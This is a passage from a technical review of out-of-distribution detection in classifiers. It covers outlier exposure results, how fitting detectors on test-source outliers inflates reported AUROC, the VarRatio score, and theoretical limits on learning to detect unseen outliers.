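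Outlier exposure mostly made detection worse on larger images and finer distinctions between classes. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with Places or YFCC15M as the outliers, and tested them on the Semantic Shift Benchmark and its ImageNet counterpart. The table shows AUROC in per cent for easy and hard unknown classes, again using the largest logit as the detection score.

| Known classes | No training outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
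|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Training on photographs of places as outliers improved detection slightly on ImageNet but reduced it on birds, cars and aircraft. A classifier can learn to reject a kitchen or a beach without learning anything about how two species of sparrow differ. Wang and colleagues conclude that suitable outliers are hard to find for large benchmarks.

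Scale may not be the whole explanation, because outlier exposure barely changed the average AUROC on CIFAR-100, which is also a small benchmark. With all 100 classes as the known classes, the average was 79.6% with outlier exposure and 79.8% without it. AUROC rose by about nine points each on house numbers and textures, but fell by between five and nine points on three sets of scenes. The near-perfect results with CIFAR-10 are therefore not typical even of small images.

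Seifi and colleagues avoided using Tiny Images, a huge collection used in earlier studies, as training outliers, partly because it covers almost every kind of object and probably overlaps with many sets of known classes. Its breadth also makes it doubtful that the test outliers are unseen, so a high score after training on it may show only that the collection already included the test classes.

### A test that keeps the two kinds of outlier apart

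*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a benchmark that separates training outliers from test outliers. It contains 158 datasets of time series, such as heart recordings, sounds and movements. Each dataset in turn supplies the known classes, and the others supply outliers. An outlier dataset is near-OOD if it records the same type of signal as the known dataset, and far-OOD otherwise. A detector tested on near-OOD inputs trains only on far-OOD outliers, and vice versa.

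The HyperTF detector learns class prototypes on a sphere with the normalised softmax. When training outliers are available, it adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together two altered versions of the same outlier and pushes them away from other outliers and from known inputs. An optional step, MixOE, mixes training examples to make the outliers more varied. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, using Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings. The univariate datasets record one signal, and the multivariate ones record several.

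| Datasets | Test outliers | No training outliers | With outliers | With outliers and MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | Near | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| Univariate | Far | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Multivariate | Near | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| Multivariate | Far | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

Training outliers from the other group improved three of the four results, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and made the fourth worse. The fourth worsened because of the rarer signal types, which the study groups as "other". Their FPR95 rose from 1.3% to 5.6%, while all five larger groups improved slightly. Lunardi and colleagues point out that far-OOD tests depend on a smaller and less varied set of training outliers.

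The gains came with a drop in the F1 score for labelling known inputs, from 82.5% to 79.1% on the univariate datasets and from 81.7% to 80.7% on the multivariate ones.

Standard outlier exposure, with softmax confidence as the score, did far worse. On near-OOD inputs, its FPR95 was 72.6% for univariate and 76.1% for multivariate datasets, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for a softmax classifier trained without outliers. Training a sound classifier to have low confidence on heart recordings, for example, evidently did little to help it recognise unfamiliar sounds.

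The benchmark does not test a detector on the group that supplied its training outliers, so it does not measure how much larger the gain on seen outliers would have been. The training and test outliers may also not be fully separate. To fit the network, the researchers stretch or shrink every outlier series to the length of the known ones, and copy or drop signals until the number matches. This processing can leave traces in both training and test outliers that the known inputs lack, and a detector could learn to recognise those traces instead of the unfamiliar signals.

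## How much of a fitted detector's gain survives a new source of outliers?

Example outliers can also be used after training to fit a score on top of the unchanged classifier, for instance by choosing one constant in a formula or weighting every feature. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the gain from such a fit remains when the test outliers come from a dataset not used for fitting. They kept the test images the same and changed only the outliers used for fitting, so the result does not depend on whether the seen or the unseen classes were harder.

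### Earlier tests on a third dataset

The usual test uses two datasets, one in-distribution (ID) and one of outliers. Researchers tune the detector on some of the outliers and test it on the rest, which *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) calls one-vs-one evaluation. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) added a third dataset, so that detectors learned to separate the ID images from one outlier dataset and were then tested on another. Using different image datasets and random noise in these roles gave 308 combinations for each method.

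The simplest method was a network trained directly to tell ID images from outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the two datasets it had trained on, but its accuracy on outliers from a third dataset averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. In general, the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the training outliers lost the most accuracy when the outliers came from a dataset they hadn't trained on.

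That comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the methods also used different inputs. The direct classifier used whole images, while a softmax threshold uses a single number. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so part of the drop may come from a threshold that didn't suit the new outliers.

Domain generalisation, a neighbouring field, studies models that must work on kinds of data absent from their training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls choosing settings on the test domain "oracle selection" and recommends that researchers disclaim any result they obtain this way.

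In OOD detection, several early papers tuned on the test samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave OpenOOD separate validation outliers. The CIFAR benchmarks use 1,000 images from 20 held-out classes of TinyImageNet, and the ImageNet benchmark uses 1,763 held-out images from OpenImage-O. The other images in both datasets are test outliers, so these test images come from the same sources as the validation images. Researchers still tune on validation outliers. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, searches 80 combinations of two constants and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation data.

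### Two protocols that differ in one respect

Lee and Kang split the ID validation images into halves A and B, and each outlier dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then fit the same kind of score twice:

w(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and t_a

h(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets

They call w the within protocol and h the hold-out protocol. The inflation is the average difference over the outlier datasets:

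I = average over t of [w(t) − h(t)]

The within protocol tests on new images, so a detector can't do well by memorising individual ones. But t_a and t_b share everything typical of their dataset, such as its subjects, cameras, cropping and resizing. A score fitted on house numbers might end up rejecting anything with large digits in the middle. It would do just as well on the second half of the house numbers, so that test could not show whether the fit helps with unfamiliar animals.

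The within fit uses only data from the test dataset, while the hold-out fit must suit several other datasets at once, which makes the inflation larger than it might otherwise be. A detector fitted on all the datasets together, including the test one, would probably score below w, so not all of the inflation comes from adding the test dataset to the fit.

### VarRatio, a reference that fits nothing

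In the ImageNet tests, Lee and Kang used five outlier datasets and 11 public networks, some convolutional and some transformers. For CIFAR-100, they trained six architectures three times each and tested them on six outlier datasets.

They scaled every embedding to length 1 and then whitened it, transforming the space so that embeddings vary equally in every direction around their class means. After whitening, the squared straight-line distance d_c to the mean of class c, which serves as the class's prototype, equals the squared Mahalanobis distance.

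The reference score builds on Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, who noticed that a known image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An outlier tends to be fairly far from every class, so its distances vary less. With the sign chosen so that a higher score means a more likely outlier, the MahaVar score is

min_c d_c − α Var_c(d_c)

where Var_c is the variance over the classes. Kim and Yoon choose the constant α on OpenOOD's validation outliers. Lee and Kang wanted a score with nothing to choose, and took a ratio instead:

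S = log min_c d_c − log Var_c(d_c)

This score is called VarRatio. Suppose there are three classes, and a known image has squared distances of 1, 9 and 9. The variance is 14.2 and the score is −2.65. An outlier with squared distances of 4, 9 and 9 has a variance of 5.6 and a score of −0.33. Its higher score makes it look less ID-like. Doubling all lengths in the space would multiply the squared distances by 4 and their variance by 16, which lowers every score by log 4 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

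VarRatio is a strong reference on average. It had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++, the length-normalised version of the Mahalanobis distance, on 16 of the 17 networks, by an average of 1.7 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. But on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 it reached only 76.5%, against 78.1% for softmax confidence. Earlier benchmark results also partly influenced its form, because Kim and Yoon had already shown on much the same outlier datasets that the variance helps.

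### What is left on a new dataset

The fitted scores range from a single constant to a neural network. The linear fits are ridge discriminants, which are weighted sums with a penalty on large weights. Some use 13 summary numbers, such as the distance to the nearest class, the variance of the distances, the largest logit, and one minus the highest cosine with a class mean. Others use the whole whitened embedding. The table gives AUROC in per cent under the within protocol ("reported") and the hold-out protocol ("kept").

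| Fit | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept | Inflation | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio (no fit) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0 |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| 13 summary numbers, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| 13 summary numbers, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
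| Embedding, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |
| Embedding, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 7.68 | 94.21 | 74.54 | 19.67 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the embedding appears to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remain when the outliers come from a new source. This smaller gain appeared on all 11 networks. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of fit appears to gain 13.7 points but is 6.1 points worse than fitting nothing when the outliers come from a new source. A researcher who looked only at the reported column would choose the linear fit on both benchmarks.

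The difference is clearer at a fixed threshold. With the linear fit on ImageNet embeddings, the reported FPR95 is 5.0%, but the detector accepts 35.3% of outliers from a new dataset. VarRatio accepts 41.7%. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit's reported FPR95 is 26.2%, but it accepts 79.8% of outliers from a new dataset, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

Every outlier dataset contributes to the inflation, but by different amounts. For the linear fit on ImageNet embeddings, the inflation was 15.1 points on SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble the known ones, and 2.8 points on OpenImage-O. SSB-hard also supplies 56% of the outlier images, so holding it out removes more than half of the fitting data as well as the hardest source.

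### Is one tuned constant safe?

Lee and Kang also tested the common practice of choosing MahaVar's constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset. The inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, and they conclude that choosing a single number this way is sound.

The result is reassuring, but this test is less demanding than the others. On four of the five ImageNet datasets, neither version of the constant was fitted to the test outliers, because one came from OpenImage-O and the other from all the datasets except the test one. The near-zero figure mostly shows that OpenImage-O alone works as well as several datasets together for setting the constant. The averages also hide variation on CIFAR-100, where the inflation ranged from −1.19 to 0.52 points across architectures.

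The gain from tuning was also small to begin with. The tuned constant reached 89.40% on ImageNet, 0.27 points above VarRatio, and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, 0.10 points below it. Lee and Kang did not test two constants chosen jointly on the validation outliers. Their closest test was a linear fit with two weights, one for the nearest distance and one for the variance. Fitting it on the test dataset itself inflated its results by 0.67 and 1.69 points, only slightly more than tuning one constant the same way.

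### Hiding which class is near

Extra parameters explain little of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers as the input but replaced the 13 fitted weights with a network of about 540,000 weights. On ImageNet, the inflation rose from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the AUROC on new datasets fell only slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

The choice of features used in the fit matters much more. A prototype detector normally uses the distance to the nearest prototype, regardless of class, so exchanging the names of two classes would not change its score. A weighted sum of the embedding can respond to one particular class. If many of the training outliers happen to lie near the class "honeycomb", the fit can learn to treat inputs near that class as likely outliers, which does not help detect outliers near buses.

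To isolate this effect, Lee and Kang listed the distances to all the class means in two ways. In the unsorted list, each position always belongs to the same class. The sorted list runs from the smallest distance to the largest, so a position no longer identifies a class. Both lists contain the same numbers, including one extra entry for the squared length of the whitened embedding. They then formed 13 random weighted sums of each list, which are the 13 directions in the table, and fitted one weight to each sum.

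| What the fit reads, in 13 directions | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept | Inflation | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 90.79 | 88.52 | 2.27 | 85.35 | 79.70 | 5.65 |
| Unsorted distances | 75.13 | 63.68 | 11.45 | 82.44 | 64.61 | 17.83 |
| Embedding | 69.35 | 58.44 | 10.92 | 75.11 | 54.70 | 20.41 |

Fitting on unsorted distances inflated the detector's gain more than fitting on sorted distances on all 17 networks. Both fits have the same number of weights and use the same distances, so the difference must come from information about which class is near, which sorting removes.

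Inflation was also larger for unsorted than for sorted distances when the fit could use the whole list. It was 3.11 points for sorted and 8.33 for unsorted distances on ImageNet, and 6.83 and 16.83 on CIFAR-100. This makes it less likely that the unsorted distances had a larger gap simply because thirteen random sums of an unsorted list make a poor detector.

With the whole list of distances, unsorted input did better than sorted input on new ImageNet outliers (90.11% against 88.94%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (76.12% against 80.02%). Class identity, which sorting removes, can therefore help on a new dataset. A large inflation makes the reported figure misleading, but the detector may still be the better one.

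The three-class example shows how sorting helps. Known images are equally likely to have distances (1, 9, 9), (9, 1, 9) or (9, 9, 1). Outliers from dataset P lie nearest to class 1, at (4, 9, 9), and outliers from dataset Q lie nearest to class 2, at (9, 4, 9). After sorting, every known image has distances (1, 9, 9) and every outlier has distances (4, 9, 9), so a score fitted on P works equally well on Q.

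Without sorting, the average known image is at (6.33, 6.33, 6.33), and P differs from it by (−2.33, 2.67, 2.67). A score based on this difference might weight the three distances by −7, 8 and 8. It averages 57 for known images, 116 for P and 41 for Q, so the outliers from Q look more ID-like than the average known image.

### A length times an angle

For linear scores, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss. Let x be the list of numbers that the fit reads, and let Δ_t be the displacement of outlier dataset t, meaning its average x minus the average x of known images. Assume that known images and outliers have the same covariance matrix Σ. A score w · x then separates them by

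d′ = w · Δ_t / √(wᵀ Σ w)

This is the difference between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations. The weights that make it largest are w = Σ⁻¹Δ_t, and these are what the within protocol finds. Substituting them gives

d′ (within) = √(Δ_tᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_t) = ‖Δ_t‖

where the last expression defines the length of a displacement. The hold-out protocol finds w = Σ⁻¹Δ̄ instead, where Δ̄ is the average displacement of the other datasets, weighted by their numbers of images. Its separation is

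d′ (hold-out) = Δ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_t / ‖Δ̄‖ = ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ

with θ the angle between Δ_t and Δ̄, measured with the same matrix Σ⁻¹. Subtracting the two gives the loss of separation:

loss = ‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ)

A fitted detector loses nothing on new outliers that are displaced in the same direction as the old ones, at any distance. It loses all of its separation if the new displacement is at right angles to the old one. In the three-class example, the cosine between the displacements of P and Q is −0.27 before sorting and 1 after, using ordinary angles that ignore the covariance.

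The table applies the formula to two fits on ImageNet, each with 13 weights.

| What the fit reads | Length | cos θ | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 summary numbers | 1.61 | 0.891 | 1.61 × 0.109 = 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 random directions of the embedding | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.55 × 0.597 = 0.33 | 0.41 |

With the summary numbers, outliers are almost three times as far from the known images, yet the separation shrinks about half as much when the outliers come from a new source, because outliers from different datasets move in nearly the same direction.

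The difference looks larger in AUROC because a given loss of separation lowers AUROC by fewer points near the top of the scale. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted AUROC then falls from 87.3% to 84.5% for the summary numbers and from 65.1% to 56.2% for the random directions.

The formula also explains why wider fits inflate more. Going from 2 random directions of the embedding to 1,024 increased the average length from 0.16 to 3.55, while the cosine rose only from 0.41 to 0.49. With more directions, each outlier dataset differed more from known images, but mostly in ways that the other outlier datasets did not share.

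Across 274 combinations of an ImageNet network and an input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. The formula follows algebraically from its assumptions, so this agreement mainly tests how well those assumptions, a shared covariance and bell-shaped scores, describe real networks. They do so fairly well. Depending on the input, the average measured loss was between three quarters and five thirds of the predicted loss.

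Lee and Kang point out that a practitioner can compute the loss from the fitting data without running the hold-out test. This saves some computing, but the calculation still requires outliers from at least two datasets, which are enough to run the hold-out test too. Neither method gives the loss on a source that nobody has collected.

### Does this apply to margin-trained prototypes?

Nobody has tested this on networks trained with ArcFace, CosFace or CIDER. None of the study's 17 networks used these methods, so its prototypes are averages taken after training. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with plain cross-entropy. Lee and Kang left out label smoothing and mixup because both change the geometry they wanted to measure. The ImageNet networks were existing public classifiers.

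The highest cosine with any prototype has zero inflation because it has nothing to fit. Inflation becomes a concern when someone fits weights to the cosines of individual classes, or tunes a margin, a temperature or a number of prototypes on outliers. Tighter classes reduce the covariance Σ, which could make the displacements longer. The formula also depends on the angle between the displacements of two outlier datasets, and it is unknown how a margin would change that angle.

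The formula is exact only for linear scores with a shared covariance, and Lee and Kang extend it to their neural network only by analogy. Beyond the single constant, they fitted only ridge discriminants and one type of network. Both benchmarks consist of images, and the inflation differed greatly between them, so we can't assume that 7 or 20 points is typical of other data.

The inflation was still falling when the hold-out fit used all the other outlier datasets in the benchmarks. With the full unsorted list on CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.9 points when the fit used one other dataset to 16.8 when it used five.

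### Tuning without any outliers

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, avoid choosing an outlier dataset by using known classes as outliers. They remove some classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as outliers for that network. They repeat this with different random choices and look for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all the new networks. They then apply these settings to the original network, which was trained on every class.

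The number of classes to remove has to be chosen, because removing too few gives little variety and removing too many produces networks unlike the original. Mondal and colleagues tried removing 5 to 40 classes on CIFAR-100 in steps of five, with ten random choices for each number, which required training 80 extra networks.

Their method helped most with detectors that have many settings. One of these, PLF, reshapes the features with a seven-parameter piecewise linear function. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC averaged over six outlier datasets was 67.6% after tuning on random noise, 80.1% after tuning on slightly perturbed known images, and 80.9% after tuning on removed classes.

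They also compared removed classes with OpenOOD's validation outliers and described the results as generally comparable. For PLF, the results are comparable on CIFAR-100 but not everywhere. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Known classes | Near-OOD, given outliers | Near-OOD, removed classes | Far-OOD, given outliers | Far-OOD, removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.74 | 86.75 | 92.66 | 90.63 |
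| CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 80.93 | 80.69 | 80.43 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.23 | 82.69 | 93.23 | 89.96 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.82 | 78.08 | 95.27 | 91.90 |

On both ImageNet benchmarks, using removed classes as outliers instead of the given ones slightly improved near-OOD results but worsened far-OOD results by more than three points. This makes sense because a removed ImageNet class resembles the remaining classes much more than a texture does. The given outliers also have an advantage in this comparison because they come from OpenImage-O, one of the three far-OOD test datasets.

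Lee and Kang tried the same approach to choose their single constant on CIFAR-100. The result did not perform as well as VarRatio, and the chosen value varied tenfold depending on which classes they removed.

A raw published value of MahaVar's constant α does not carry over from one network to another, although reusing one would take less computation than retraining. MahaVar subtracts a variance of squared distances from a squared distance, so the best α depends on the scale of the whitened space. For two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training recipe, Lee and Kang found best α values of 0.0761 and 0.0073.

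They corrected for this by expressing α relative to the ratio of the average nearest distance to the average variance, both measured on the training images. With that correction, Kim and Yoon's recommended value beat Mahalanobis++ on all 11 ImageNet networks. Its average AUROC was 89.03%, against 89.08% for VarRatio, which has no such constant.

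## Can detection of unseen outliers be guaranteed?

Lee and Kang's hold-out test needs outliers that somebody has already collected, but a guarantee would also have to cover outliers nobody has collected. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can succeed for every possible distribution of outliers. They also found conditions under which a method can succeed, but the most useful of these are assumptions about the outliers.

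### What "learnable" means

Fang and colleagues treat a detection problem as a set of domains, any of which the detector might face. Each domain pairs a distribution of known inputs with a distribution of outliers. The learning algorithm gets n labelled examples of known inputs and no outliers. It then picks a rule h from a fixed set H, and h gives every input either a known label or the label "unknown".

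If a share α of the test inputs are outliers, the expected error of the rule is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on known inputs and R_out its error on outliers. The problem is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

E[R_α(h_n)] − min_h R_α(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set and every α. Here h_n is the rule that the algorithm picks after n examples, the minimum is over all the rules in H, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

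The same ε(n) has to work for every domain, which is a strict requirement. But the algorithm only has to approach the error of the best rule in H, so its error can still be high on a learnable problem.

### When outliers overlap with known inputs

Suppose a detector can measure only the size of an input. Half of the known inputs are small and half are medium, while half of the outliers are medium and half are large. The detector should accept small inputs and reject large ones, but a medium input could be either known or an outlier.

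| Rule for medium inputs | Error on known inputs | Error on outliers | Total error, 10% outliers | Total error, 90% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Reject | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% |

The best rule depends on how common outliers are. The training examples contain no outliers, so they look the same in both cases and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the rules. Accepting each medium input with probability one half gives an error of 25% in both cases, compared with 5% for the best rule.

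However a rule treats medium inputs, its error rates on known inputs and on outliers add up to at least 50%. The algorithm must bring its error on known inputs down to zero to match the best rule when outliers are very rare, and its error on outliers down to zero to match the best rule when nearly every input is an outlier. No rule can do both, so the problem is not learnable.

Fang and colleagues turn this argument into a general test, the linear condition. The algorithm's expected error is linear in α because its training data do not depend on α. If the lowest possible error is not linear in α, the algorithm cannot match it at every α. In the example, the lowest possible error rises to 25% at α = 0.5 and then falls. A problem that includes every possible domain has some with this kind of overlap, so no algorithm can solve it unless H contains only one way to divide known from unknown.

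AUROC does not depend on α, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved impossibility results for it too. With the same known inputs as before, if all the outliers are medium, ranking small inputs as more ID-like than medium ones gives an AUROC of 75%. If all the outliers are small instead, the same ranking gives 25%. The known examples are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which ranking is better.

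### Is it enough that they never overlap?

Most people would say that a toaster and a dog do not overlap. Unfortunately, that alone does not make detection learnable.

Suppose the known inputs are a randomly chosen half of the numbers from one to a million, and the outliers are the other half. A training set of 1,000 examples reveals the status of at most 1,000 numbers, so the algorithm's answers for the rest are guesses. More examples would help, but for any fixed number of examples, if the pool of numbers is large enough, most of the answers will still be guesses.

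The 2022 proof for inputs that never overlap applies to sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the rules can label points. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary classification to be learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the proof to sets of rules without this restriction, so more flexible rules do not help. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a set of rules with finite VC dimension contains a perfect rule for every domain. Their counterexample uses simple rules, each accepting every number between 0 and 1 except one.

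Fang and colleagues require the same number of examples to be enough for every domain. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability, and their main change is to add a weaker, non-uniform definition, in which the number of examples needed can vary between domains with no upper limit. The table shows what they proved under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
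|---|---|---|
| Known inputs and outliers never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fill a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fill a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, convex region, and known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

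The algorithm for the second row accepts an input if it lies within τ of any training example. By assumption, no outlier lies that close, so the algorithm never accepts one. It also rejects fewer known inputs as the examples accumulate. The algorithm uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Fang and colleagues had already shown that a nearest-neighbour detector works under a similar assumption.

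A smooth density also helps, because if the density of outliers is zero at a known example and cannot change quickly, few outliers can lie close to that example.

Even if convexity is assumed, so that the algorithm can accept everything between its training examples, the accepted region can exclude nearly all the known inputs. Suppose nearly all of these inputs lie on the edge of a disc. Joining any finite number of them with straight lines gives a polygon, which contains almost none of the edge.

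### What the conditions mean for prototypes

Embeddings of length 1 always meet the size condition because they lie on a sphere. Compact classes also reduce the number of examples needed. If every embedding of a class is within 15 degrees of its prototype, any two are within 30 degrees of each other, so a single example with a 30-degree threshold covers the class. If the known embeddings filled a sphere in 128 dimensions, covering them with the same threshold would take more than 10³⁸ examples.

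The guarantee holds only if every outlier is more than 30 degrees from every known embedding. Training on known classes cannot ensure this gap, and no number of known examples can confirm it.

Other conditions are easier to meet but give weaker guarantees. Fang and colleagues proved that when known and unknown inputs never overlap, detection is learnable with fully connected networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the theorem guarantees success only as the number of training examples grows without limit.

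They also studied problems with a finite number of known distributions, which is realistic for someone who has one training set. Such a problem is learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single rule performs nearly as well as possible on both the known inputs and every outlier distribution that might accompany them. Whether this compatibility condition holds again depends on which outliers might appear.

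### What the encoder throws away

All of these results assume that the algorithm can use everything in the input. A prototype detector uses only the embedding, so if a known and an unknown input have the same embedding, any score computed from it will be the same for both, whether it is based on the cosine, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or the logits.

For example, suppose a network learns to tell red circles from red squares, and the outliers are blue circles. One encoder records only the shape, in two numbers. Another adds a third number, which is 1 for blue and 0 for red. The prototypes are the embeddings of a red circle and a red square.

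| Input | Shape only | Best cosine | Shape and colour | Best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Red square | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Blue circle (outlier) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.707 |

The AUROC is 50% with the first encoder and 100% with the second. Yet both classify the known shapes perfectly and have the same training loss, because every training image is red and the third number is always 0. The loss therefore doesn't favour the encoder that can detect the outlier.

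Training for compactness could even favour the worse encoder. If some of the training circles were slightly purple, with embeddings of (1, 0, 0.3), their cosine with the prototype (1, 0, 0) would be 0.958. An encoder that ignored colour would raise this cosine to 1 and lower the loss.

A gap between images therefore does not guarantee a gap between their embeddings. For example, the embeddings of red and blue circles overlap completely under the first encoder, even though the images never overlap.

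### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem affects the whole approach of detecting outliers with a classifier trained on known classes. Distances between embeddings measure whether an input has unusual features, and softmax scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label fits. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

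Their simplest experiment resembles the circles example. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of new images correctly. With dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the two had almost the same embeddings.

This case is extreme because cats were the only known animal. Wang and colleagues reached 92.5% without any training outliers, with four CIFAR-10 classes as the unknowns. A network that has to separate more classes usually keeps more features, and some of those also reveal outliers.

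Li and colleagues therefore also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of known images from those of a particular outlier dataset, then tested it on new images from both. Even after training on examples of the outliers, the classifiers could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar images from other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better.

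A second loss comes from using the wrong features. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the embeddings and chose how many by testing on the outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But a choice that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Lee and Kang's displacement formula predicts such losses when outliers from different datasets move in different directions.

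Softmax confidence can be low on known inputs and high on outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which lowers the network's confidence even though they are in-distribution, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. A ResNet-50's confidence was as high on striped textures as on known images. Averaged over 14 networks and three outlier datasets, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 66.5%. Stripes look nothing like most ImageNet classes, so even an outlier that a person would consider far from the known classes can land among their embeddings.

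#### Does a better model of the known data help?

Another approach is to model the distribution of the known data and reject improbable inputs. Li and colleagues object that the best model of the known data may not be the best detector. In their example, known inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

Scoring inputs by their true probability density under the known distribution gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the known data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because larger values now get higher outlier scores.

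I think this example also supports the density model. If the outliers were centred at −2 instead, the shifted model would score 7.9%, while the accurate one would still score 85.5%. The shifted model is the better choice only if someone already knows which side the outliers are on.

#### Where outlier exposure fails, and what it costs

Li and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, using 597 classes of small photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most test sets of unknown classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because they look different from photographs.

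Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that belonged to the ten known classes but came from other collections or had added noise, blur or similar changes. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of images can also lower its confidence on unusual images of known classes, such as the pencil sketch of a poodle.

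A separate class for unknown inputs had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly at rejecting hamsters and mice.

### Is it enough to handle the likely outliers?

No real detector faces every possible outlier. A plankton camera will record bubbles and fish eggs, but its detector doesn't need to recognise skyscrapers as outliers. In theory, a smaller set of possible domains can be learnable even when the full set is not. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

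The reply is good when the likely outliers are known, because someone can collect examples, train on them and measure the result. But those are seen outliers, so the measurement doesn't cover unseen ones.

Rare kinds of outlier can still cause much of the harm. Suppose 95% of future outliers are of a familiar kind, of which the detector accepts 5%, and the other 5% are of a new kind, of which it accepts 80%. Overall it accepts only about 8.8% of outliers, but 46% of those it accepts are of the new kind. If the new kind is a new disease, an average over likely outliers hides the most important failure, which is that the detector accepts 80% of the cases of that disease.

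Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability is

α p_out(x) / [α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)]

where p_in and p_out are the densities of known inputs and outliers. Known examples provide information only about p_in, so such a method still has to assume something about p_out and α.

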